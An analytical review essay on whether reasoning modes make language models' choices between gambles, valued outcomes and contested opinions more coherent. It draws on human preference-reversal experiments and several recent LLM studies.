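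The students first chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. After choosing the safer bet in a pair, 127 of the students always reversed their preference by putting a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

The two researchers concluded that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. The students priced the riskier bets an average of $3.56 above expected value and the safer bets an average of seven cents below it. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so the odds matter more.

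Random mistakes can't explain the result. Suppose a share p of the students' true preferences favour the safer bet, and the students sometimes make mistakes when choosing or pricing. To fit this experiment's data, p × (1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25.

Careful thought didn't remove the reversals either. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times. Before the third answer, the experimenter reminded them of the first two and invited them to reconsider. Eleven still reversed at least some of the time. When the experimenter explained the inconsistency to these eleven, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after seeing how someone could use a money pump to take their money, and two refused to change anything.

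A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives an example of the money pump. One student preferred the safer of two bets but valued it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. Lichtenstein sold him the riskier bet for 550 points, traded him the safer bet for it, and then bought the safer bet back for 401, which left the student with no bet and 149 fewer points. He saw the problem at once but still preferred the safer bet and still thought 399 points was too little for the riskier one.

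The effect also occurs in people who aren't students. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) gives a different explanation, that unlike options are hard to compare. It also found reversals in experiments with delayed payments, where people tended to choose the payment with the shorter wait but put a higher value on the one with the longer wait. An experimental manipulation eliminated these reversals. If the difficulty of comparison causes reversals, longer thinking should help, because it lets a reasoner reduce each gamble to a single number.

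### The same test on four language models

The LessWrong experiment of May 2026 ran this test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each at its lowest and highest reasoning setting. In 28 pairs, one gamble had better odds and the other a larger prize, and in eight more, one gamble was simply better. The author registered the plan before collecting the data.

For each pair, the model answered three questions in separate sessions: which gamble it preferred, and the price at which it would sell each one. The experiment took 25,920 calls, with ten runs of each combination of 36 pairs, three questions, three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and four models.

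The main measure is the inconsistency rate. Let c be the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and v the share of price comparisons in which it prices the safer gamble higher, with ties counting as half. The rate is

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v.

Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time. Its inconsistency rate is 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59. Part of this could be chance, because the formula pairs every choice with every price. But with 80% of choices and only 35% of prices favouring the safer gamble, at least 45% of the pairs must disagree, however they are matched. This minimum is the difference between c (0.80) and v (0.35).

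The table compares the models' results, for prompts that gave probabilities as decimals, with those of the students in 1971.

| | Chose safer, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier, priced safer higher | Total inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% | 45.6% |
| Students, real money and repeated questions | 32.1% | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| Models, lowest setting | 38.9% | 9.5% | 48.4% |
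| Models, highest setting | 25.4% | 5.3% | 30.7% |

The models and the students faced different gambles, and the students' figures compare each person's choices with that person's own prices, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Still, the models made the same kind of error as the students, and the highest reasoning setting reduced but did not eliminate that error.

The forced minimum fell less, from 34.2% to 27.1%. Of the total improvement of 17.7 percentage points, 7.1 came from choices and prices moving closer together on average, and 10.6 came from answers varying less between runs. On this measure, the highest setting removed most of the variation between runs but only about a fifth of the persistent conflict between choices and prices.

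The treatment of ties makes the remaining conflict harder to interpret. A model that calculates expected values might give two equally valuable gambles the same price and always choose the safer one. This would be coherent, because the model is indifferent between them, but c would be 1 and v would be 0.5, so its inconsistency rate and its forced minimum would both be 0.50. Some pairs in the experiment had nearly equal expected values, and the analysis treated prices within 25 cents of each other as tied. If more reasoning brings a model's prices closer to expected value, it will also produce more ties, so the experiment may understate how much the higher setting helped. Repeating the analysis without tied prices would show whether this matters.

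Inconsistency fell in all four models, most for Claude and least for GPT-5.5. It was low throughout on pairs where one gamble was simply better, so the models could compare gambles when they didn't have to weigh better odds against a bigger prize.

The paper doesn't establish why inconsistency fell. Visible replies grew from an average of 47 tokens to 452 at the highest setting, and the extra text might have affected the answers. Longer replies can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's inconsistency also fell while its replies stayed at about 50 tokens. The models may also have learned the reversal pattern from published examples, which a test with less familiar gambles could check. The experiment also doesn't show whether the reversals would persist if a model chose between the gambles and priced them in the same session.

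### Reasoning models and expected payoff

Ge and colleagues compared 20 models and 360 people with an imaginary agent that always picks the higher expected payoff. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated with that agent's choices at 0.86 to 1, while the conversational models' choices correlated at below 0.5. For people, the correlation was 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff.

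There were only three basic pairs of gambles. Each also appeared as a pair of losses, with the same amounts and probabilities.

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

A person can be coherent without agreeing with this agent. A cautious person might prefer a certain $3,500 to an 80% chance of $5,000, and also accept a certain loss of $3,500 to avoid an 80% chance of losing $5,000. These choices are coherent, since the person avoids risk both times. But the study's measure of consistency between gains and losses would give them a score of 0 out of 1, because someone who takes the certain option for gains must take the gamble for losses to count as consistent. So a high score on this measure partly reflects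 indifference to risk. The order test doesn't have this problem, and reasoning models did much better on it too.

The study's evidence that mathematical training matters comes from pairs of related open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical counterpart. Intermediate versions of Olmo 3 suggest that the difference arises early. The thinking version already chose almost entirely by expected payoff after the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Later stages made little difference when the prompt stated the probabilities.

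This leaves the role of inference-time computation unclear. Training may teach a model to answer such questions by calculating expected value, and the reasoning tokens may then let it do the calculation. But the mathematical Qwen model's choices hardly changed when the prompt asked for only a letter. If it followed that instruction, it didn't need written reasoning to make those choices. To isolate the effect of computation, researchers would have to give one reasoning model different token budgets on the same gambles.

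### Four axioms with thinking off and on

Tak and colleagues come closer to this by switching thinking on and off in the same Qwen3 models. Thinking models did better on the axiom tests. The researchers also ran experiments that gave the models no goal, which reveal more about a model's own preferences.

One of these offered a choice between a certain sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched to the gamble almost exactly when its expected value rose above the certain sum. Without thinking, models' choices often barely changed with the difference.

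Another experiment offered models coin tosses with a possible gain and a possible loss of $5 to $14. The thinking Qwen3 models weighed gains and losses about equally. Some models without thinking became more willing to accept a toss as the possible loss grew. No sensible preference explains this, so these models probably failed to process the question. Some of the benefit of thinking may therefore come from understanding the task rather than from any effect on preferences.

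Thinking didn't remove every departure from expected value. In the test of ambiguity aversion, a model could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls, or from an urn with an unknown mix. Most models, including thinking models, chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people usually do.

This preference can be coherent. A model that always prefers the known urn may believe that red balls make up less than half of the unknown one. The experimenter would also have to offer the bet on black to expose a conflict. If the model strictly preferred the known urn again, it would be acting as if red and black each had a probability below one half, even though one of them must be drawn. Tak and his co-authors offered bets only on red, so their result shows strong caution about unknown odds but not a contradiction.

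Emotional prompts shifted the models' choices much further. When a prompt told thinking models to act as if they felt mild fear, they never gambled, however favourable the odds. A prompt to act angry made Qwen3-4B gamble more, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the certain sum. The scores on the axioms fell only slightly, so a model can remain fairly consistent within an emotional role while its preferences differ greatly between roles.

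In one example, Qwen3-4B was prompted to act afraid and had to choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The gamble saves more lives whatever happens. The model correctly calculated that it would save 3.5 lives on average, but decided that a frightened person would want certainty and chose to save one.

Tak and his co-authors found that thinking models followed such emotional instructions more faithfully than non-thinking models. More reasoning can therefore make choices more consistent under one prompt but also more dependent on what the prompt says.

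### A stable preference or a textbook calculation?

Thinking might help a model express preferences that its quick answers reflect only roughly. Or the model might recognize a familiar type of question and calculate expected value because that is the standard method. Choices between gambles should become more consistent in either case, but only in the first should thinking preserve the model's existing attitude to risk and improve consistency even when there is nothing to calculate.

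Language models show some stable preferences even when they answer without reasoning. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, twelve models chose between investments by answering with a single token. Each investment had a stated average return and level of risk. Their choices showed almost no circular preferences, and all twelve avoided risk, though the degree varied by the company that made the model. The strength of their preferences was less consistent, and could change with the order of the options or the addition of a clearly worse third option.

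The reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that Ge and colleagues tested all behaved much like the same risk-neutral agent. If thinking brought out the preferences that models show without it, these models should have avoided risk to different degrees. This suggests that thinking replaces those preferences with a calculation, though the comparison is indirect because the two studies used different models and different kinds of choices.

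The reasoning text sometimes includes guesses about what a question is testing. When asked whether it would prefer $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B wrote that "the question is probably testing" whether it knew it couldn't make such a choice. Its reasoning went back and forth at length before concluding that it should say it was indifferent. It then answered $30, which was sensible but didn't follow from the reasoning.

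Thinking models also remain inconsistent when a task requires no calculation. Tak and colleagues asked for the lowest price at which a model would sell an item, such as a plain mug or a notebook, and the highest price at which it would buy it. People usually set a higher price for selling than for buying. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89. A trader could sell it an item at the higher price, buy the item back at the lower one, and make $2.72 each time. The researchers suspected that the model was treating the item as unwanted, but its selling price was still only $4.13 when they described the item as a gift that someone else wanted to buy.

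A simple rule may also produce a pattern of choices that looks correct. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 or more in ten years. Many prompts set a date by which the money had to be useful. If that date was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

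Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always or almost always chose the $20,000 in these cases. The study attributes the Claude models' success to a cutoff: they took the smaller sum for dates less than ten years away and the larger sum for dates ten or more years away. Other answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 support this interpretation. When no date was given, Sonnet chose the larger sum 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. Both models' choices also depended on order when the date was 20 or 50 years away.

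The evidence for a fixed cutoff is weaker for Opus. It switched at ten years, but so would a model that reasoned correctly, because the larger sum arrives after ten years. Opus also kept choosing the larger sum at 20 and 50 years, in at least 97% of its answers. The researchers could test whether Opus uses a fixed cutoff or reasons about the dates by moving the larger payment to seven years and checking whether the switch moves too.

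The same study has a clearer example of a model following a rule instead of comparing the amounts. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised a delayed reward to as much as 20 times the immediate one and looked for the point at which a model would agree to wait. Qwen3-4B had such a point on 26 of 27 questions without a chain of thought, but on only 10 with one. With a chain of thought, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, reasoning that immediate money is useful. It seems to have applied familiar financial advice without checking whether it made sense for these amounts. In Qwen3-8B, the chain of thought had the opposite effect, raising the number of questions with a switching point from 8 to 12.

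Some results suggest that some models do this calculation even without familiar wording. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still mostly chose by expected payoff. The smaller open reasoning models did this much less often. A list of payoffs looks less like a textbook gamble, but a model can still solve it by averaging the payoffs.

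A problem's subject matter can also affect models' choices when its structure stays the same. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that describing outcomes as gains or losses changed models' choices far more in military scenarios than in civilian ones. A model that relied only on the arithmetic would make the same choices in both.

The calculation explanation fits most of this evidence better, at least for gambles with stated amounts and probabilities. An improvement that comes from calculation can still be real, because an agent that maximized expected value in every situation would be coherent however it had learned to do so. But these experiments mostly use money, which gives the model a ready-made scale of value. A stricter test would use outcomes without prices, so that the model had to assign a value to each one before calculating.

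## Comparing outcomes of rising value with reasoning off and on

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of choices between outcomes with no common price, such as a kayak and a fall in global poverty, so the models had to value each outcome themselves. They concluded that the models had coherent values, which became more coherent with scale. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenged this conclusion. They also ran six models with reasoning off and on, which tests fairly directly whether reasoning makes a model's values more coherent.

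### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika and his co-authors wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it preferred, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". The model answered each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order.

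The researchers then looked for a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome, that would reproduce these choices. Because a model doesn't always choose the same way, their version gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

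They fitted the function to about 9,000 of the roughly 125,000 possible pairs and used it to predict choices on other pairs. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across 23 models, accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triplets of outcomes formed a preference cycle. The paper describes the rise in accuracy as an effect of scale, but MMLU measures a model's ability rather than its size.

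### What a good fit shows

Ajayi and her co-authors cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's warning that a utility function can be fitted to any set of choices. Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this, because their function also predicted choices it wasn't fitted to, and it failed on random answers. The cause of the remaining errors is less clear, as is whether the fitted values matter outside this kind of question.

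Some of the errors came from the order of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labeled A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, since the model had a clear preference when they changed the sum to $1,000 or $10,000. This seems plausible for GPT-4o. However, writing out a chain of thought doesn't always make order matter less. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested four small models with and without one, and found that it made the position bias stronger in all four and reversed its direction in one.

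Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether the inconsistencies could be noise around a single ranking. Their test, which assumed the noise was alike for every item, almost always rejected this explanation across seven open models and four tasks. In one task, where a model had to decide whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

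A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model combines several value systems, each internally consistent. But some models' answers about which of two US cities had more people also fit several rankings better than one, even though only one ranking is correct. OLMo 3 7B's answers required the equivalent of nearly five. So at least some of the inconsistency must come from unreliable knowledge rather than competing values.

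Prices are another way to test for a single utility function. If a model's answers value one item at $50 and another at $30, they should also give $20 as the payment that would make up for swapping the first for the second. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarizes such answers. But they studied models' judgements about what a person would want, so their result doesn't directly concern a model's own values.

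A utility function that predicts a model's choices well may not predict its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices in seven models. They then asked the models to write essays and do other tasks for an imaginary competition, where the winner's sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time.

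### Seven versions of one outcome

Ajayi and her co-authors tested whether a model's values stay consistent when an outcome changes slightly. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each by changing one valued feature. They call each set of seven a ladder.

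The slides for *Incoherent Values?* include a ladder about ten minutes of someone's happiness. In version 1, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment. In version 4, the original outcome, the person is happy, and in version 7 they are happier than they have ever been.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions and GPT-5.5 checked them, after which 100 of the 146 ladders remained. A ladder was kept only if GPT-5.5 put its seven versions in exactly the intended order. The check that each step changed only the intended feature was looser. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed it. Another 115 had inconclusive results, which the study did not count as failures, so at least 91 of the final 100 never clearly passed. Still, the tested models agreed with the intended order in 97.3% of direct comparisons between two versions.

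In the main test, a model compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. It made each comparison 20 times, again with the options in both orders. Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each version. If the model's preferences are coherent, the curve should never fall as the versions improve. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall.

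A fall in the curve can reveal a preference cycle. Suppose a model chooses version 4 over saving the alligator 70% of the time, but version 5 over saving it only 30% of the time. It usually prefers version 4 to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to version 5. If it also prefers version 5 to version 4 when it compares them directly, its preferences form a cycle. The curve for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 fell twice on this ladder, from version 3 to version 4 and from version 6 to version 7.

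A dip from 90% to 80% breaks a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. The rule requires a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C to choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C. A model that chooses version 4 over the alligator 90% of the time, and version 5 over version 4 nearly always, should therefore choose version 5 over the alligator at least 90% of the time. This rule is stricter than one that only forbids cycles. The dip doesn't create a cycle, because the model still usually prefers both versions to the alligator.

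The utility function of Mazeika and colleagues can produce a dip like this if version 5 has a much larger variance than version 4. The model would then often choose version 4 over version 5 in a direct comparison, but the tested models rarely preferred the worse version.

### Results with reasoning off and on

Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, an average of 59.5% of curves never fell. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. The test is strict, though, because a curve fails if it dips at any of its six steps. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about one step in twelve fell. A model could make such mistakes and still fit a utility function fairly well.

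The table shows the six models that the study ran with reasoning both off and on. A curve counts as having a clear upward trend if a statistical test shows that better versions won more often overall, even if the curve dips somewhere.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear upward trend, off | Clear upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
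| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

With reasoning on, the average share of curves that never fell rose from 58.0% to 69.3%, but the whole improvement came from the GPT-5.4 family. Its three models gained an average of 23.5 percentage points, while the other three lost an average of 0.9. The study's claim that reasoning matters more than model size therefore depends on one company's models.

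The benefit also varied by subject. GPT-5.4's score on outcomes about life and species rose from 56% to 90%, but its score on religion rose only from 7% to 10%. GPT-5.4 Mini gained seven points on personal freedom and 28 on global politics. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements about religion and freedom in their training data. They may be right, but the test included only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom. Each ladder gives 30 curves, so GPT-5.4's gain on religion is one extra curve.

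### Flat curves and random dips

A model can pass the test without responding to the ladder. A model that answers "A" to every question chooses the ladder outcome in exactly half the trials, because that outcome is option A half the time. All its curves are flat at 50%, and it scores 100%.

A flat curve can also be coherent, since a model might always prefer saving the alligator to giving someone ten minutes of happiness, however intense. But a flat curve is weak evidence of how the model values happiness, because it would look the same if the model ignored the differences between the seven versions.

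In all six models, fewer curves had a clear upward trend with reasoning on, so some of the improvement in the main score may come from flatter curves. Flatter curves can't explain the whole gain for GPT-5.4 Nano. With reasoning on, 58.2% of its curves never fell and 76.8% had a clear upward trend, so at least 35.0% did both. With reasoning off, at most 25.3% could have done both, because no more than that passed the main test. The same calculation doesn't rule out that flatter curves explain the entire gain for GPT-5.4 Mini and the standard GPT-5.4.

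A model can also fail the test by chance. Suppose its true win rate is 50% for one version and 60% for the next. If the trials were independent, the observed win rate over 20 trials of each would still drop about a fifth of the time. If both true rates were 50%, it would drop 44% of the time.

Chance probably mattered less than this calculation suggests. The study ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, and most win rates were close to 0 or 100%. But repeating a question at temperature 0 does little to average out the effect of its exact wording. Ajayi and colleagues used only one wording for each setting, whereas Potash used more than one.

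A more lenient measure supports part of the main result. It scores how closely each curve matches the nearest curve that only rises or only falls, with 1 as a perfect match. With reasoning on, the average score rose from 0.853 to 0.928 for GPT-5.4 Nano, and by smaller amounts for the other two GPT-5.4 models and Opus. The average fell very slightly for Nemotron and GLM-4.5. Reasoning seems to have reduced the larger dips in the GPT-5.4 models, but there is little sign that it helped Nemotron or GLM-4.5.

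### What else changed with the reasoning setting

The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as in the reasoning setting. With reasoning off, the researchers instructed the model to respond with only "A" or "B". With reasoning on, they instructed it to take its time, reason through the question and then give its answer. The wording alone might have changed the choices. The researchers could test this by giving the second prompt to models with reasoning off.

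The study also limited output to 150 tokens for GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini and 200 for the standard model, compared with 3,000 for Opus, Nemotron and GLM-4.5. The three models with the tightest limits gained the most. If these limits included hidden reasoning, some attempts would have ended before the model gave an answer. The study excluded responses without a readable answer, so the remaining ones could overrepresent questions that were easy for the GPT-5.4 models.

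The cost of each run roughly indicates how much more text the models produced with reasoning on. Turning reasoning on multiplied the cost by about 4 for GPT-5.4 Nano, 8 for Mini and 10 for the standard model. Of these three, Nano's score rose the most, though its cost rose by the smallest factor. For GLM-4.5, the cost rose about 35-fold while its score fell. Prices depend on more than reasoning length, but these figures give no sign that more computation produced more coherence.

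### Capability and size

The ladder study also gives reason to doubt that larger models have more coherent preferences. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the standard GPT-5.4 at both reasoning settings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly more than the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent, though they didn't test this.

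Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) support the earlier finding with a different method in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They asked 20 models to choose between tasks and then made them start the task they had chosen. More capable models had fewer preference cycles. Position bias might explain part of this trend, because several models strongly favoured one position. Since the order of the options was random, a model that always picks the first option seems to choose at random, and random choices form a cycle in a quarter of triplets.

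The results may conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues compared outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact, while the ladders test small differences within one kind of outcome. A capable model may be good at the first task and still make mistakes on the second. The ladder study also compares only three model sizes from one family, which is too few to establish how size affects coherence.

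### Hidden values or new rules?

Ajayi and colleagues believe that reasoning brings out values a model already has. They point out that reasoning helped least on the subjects where models were least coherent. If reasoning created coherence, they argue, it should have helped most there.

By the same argument, their comparison of models would suggest the opposite, that reasoning does create coherence, because GPT-5.4 Nano was the least coherent of the three GPT-5.4 models without reasoning and gained the most from it. But Nano also had the most room to improve. Reasoning reduced the share of failed curves by 44% in both Nano (from 74.7% to 41.8%) and Mini (from 45.9% to 25.7%).

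Nano's other results are better evidence for hidden values. Without reasoning, its choices still matched the intended order in 95.8% of direct comparisons between two versions. It could evidently distinguish the better version, but often failed to apply this distinction when it compared each version with something else. Reasoning may have helped it use a distinction it could already make.

Reasoning could also lead a model to adopt a simple rule, such as always putting an animal's life before a person's brief pleasure. The rule would give the same answer for all seven versions, which would explain why fewer curves rose clearly in every model. Something similar seemed to happen with gambles, where reasoning often replaced a model's preferences with a calculation.

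*Do LLMs Have Values? (2026)* found some evidence that reasoning changes models' values. A chain of thought shifted their scores on ten basic values, with the largest increases for hedonism and achievement. It also made their values 10% to 14% less responsive to economic, normative and hierarchical cues in the prompt. Reasoning can therefore make a model's values more consistent across situations while moving them away from those it expresses without reasoning.

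Comparing individual choices at the two settings of the ladder experiment could help distinguish these explanations. If reasoning mainly made choices consistent where they had varied across trials without it, that would suggest it was revealing preferences the model already had. If reasoning often reversed choices that the model had made in all 20 trials without it, it would be replacing those preferences.

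## Opinions and judgement calls, where no calculation settles the answer

A model can't calculate the right opinion on surrogacy or free speech the way it can calculate the expected value of a gamble. In the ladder experiment, reasoning seemed to help least on contested subjects such as religion, though very few of the ladders covered them. Other experiments include many more questions of this kind and also test whether an irrelevant detail can change a model's judgement.

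### Two kinds of consistency that moved apart

Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, asked ten models 401 multiple-choice questions on 20 topics. Fourteen of the topics had two opposing sides, such as socialism and capitalism. The rest were mostly about personal preferences, such as sports and famous people. On the two-sided topics, each answer has a score from −1 (strong support for one side) to 1 (strong support for the other), with neutral answers at 0. Models could also refuse to answer.

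Each model answered every question five times under each of three prompts. The direct prompt asked for a letter with no explanation. The reasoning prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning first. The self-reflection prompt showed the model its earlier reasoning and answer and asked it to reconsider.

One measure is stability over repeats. For each question, it is 1 minus half the average gap between pairs of answers, because the largest possible gap is 2. If a model answers "agree" (0.5) four times and "strongly agree" (1) once, four of the ten pairs differ by 0.5, so the average gap is 0.2 and the stability is 0.9.

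Another measure is agreement across the questions on a topic. It averages the five answers to each question and subtracts the standard deviation of these averages from 1. The score is 1 if the model supports one side equally strongly in every answer, and 0 if it strongly supports one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest.

The table also shows how strong the models' opinions were, measured as the average distance of their answers from neutral.

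| Model | Stability, direct | Stability, reflection | Agreement, direct | Agreement, reflection | Strength, direct | Strength, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
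| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Stability was lower with the reflection prompt than with the direct prompt in nine of the ten models, and agreement was higher in nine. Results with the reasoning prompt were usually in between. For Llama 3.3 70B, stability was 0.99 with the direct prompt, 0.96 with the reasoning prompt and 0.93 with the reflection prompt, while agreement was 0.36, 0.45 and 0.47, respectively.

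Reflection made individual answers noisier but brought the average answers on a topic slightly closer together. Both can happen because stability reflects sampling noise, while agreement is calculated after averaging most of it away. In the experiment on pricing and choosing gambles, by contrast, most of the benefit of more reasoning came from reduced noise.

Kour and colleagues found no consistent rise in refusals or invalid answers that could explain the loss of stability. They suggest that reasoning brings up conflicting considerations and takes a different course each time. This seems plausible for opinions, which have no correct answer for different lines of reasoning to converge on. The reflection prompt may also have encouraged changes, since one of its two worked examples showed a model changing its answer.

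### Did the models only become more neutral?

A model that answers "neutral" to everything has perfect agreement, so agreement could rise just because answers become milder. If every answer moved towards neutral by the same proportion, the strength of opinion and the spread of answers within a topic would both shrink by that proportion. Llama 3.3 70B came very close to this, with both falling by about a sixth. Strength also fell in both DeepSeek models, Granite 3.2 and Llama 3.2 3B. In all five models, a uniform move towards neutral predicts the agreement score under reflection to within 0.02.

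In GPT-4 Turbo, Granite 3, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5, agreement rose even though opinions became stronger, so milder answers can't explain the rise in these models. The increase in strength was tiny in Granite and Mistral, but Qwen's strength rose from 0.36 to 0.51 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.43 to 0.59. Part of GPT-4 Turbo's increase came from refusing less often, because the strength measure treats a refusal as neutral.

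Qwen and GPT-4 Turbo probably took sides more often on the two-sided topics and usually took the same side. Strength covers all 20 topics and agreement only the 14 two-sided ones, so the stronger opinions might all have been on the other six. But for these two models, strength would then have to rise by at least 0.5 on each of those six topics, which seems unlikely.

However, agreement is a looser standard than coherence. One question is whether a surrogate mother should have the right to change her mind and keep the child, and someone who supports surrogacy could reasonably answer either way. Kour and colleagues acknowledge that varied answers may reflect a nuanced view rather than a confused one.

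Some answers also changed because the model reinterpreted the question. When asked how concerned it was about AI systems using its personal data, Llama 3.3 70B first answered from a human point of view and chose "extremely concerned". On reflection, it noted that it had no personal data and chose "not at all concerned". This counts on the scale as a shift from extreme caution about AI to extreme optimism, although the model had only changed whose point of view it answered from.

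The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and were prompted to reason. The results may not apply to newer models trained to think before answering.

### Moral judgements in newer models

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) ran a small test in which five newer models judged 100 moral scenarios, three times each with thinking off and three times with it on. Each model had the same weights in both conditions, although Gemini 3 Flash's thinking could only be reduced to a minimum, not turned off.

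Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. With thinking off, every model gave both wordings the same verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs, so thinking could add at most one matching pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten matching pairs to nine with thinking on.

Another ten scenarios came in three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's race, age or nationality. The five models gave inconsistent verdicts in 9 of 50 cases with thinking off and in 5 with thinking on. Inconsistency fell in three models and rose in none, which is encouraging, but the total improvement is only four cases.

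Thinking changed a model's majority verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios. It changed the model's stated ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, in 9% to 19%. Both figures include some noise, since the stated theory also varied between identical runs in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. Still, verdicts were clearly more stable than stated reasons.

Overall agreement between the models barely changed with thinking. If thinking had replaced each model's judgement with a common calculation, as it seemed to do with gambles, their verdicts should have become more similar. Agreement did rise, from an average of 5.4 matching pairs of models out of ten to 6.7, on 21 scenarios that Madur selected because the models had disagreed on them without thinking. But some of that disagreement was probably chance, so agreement would tend to rise on a second attempt even if thinking had no effect.

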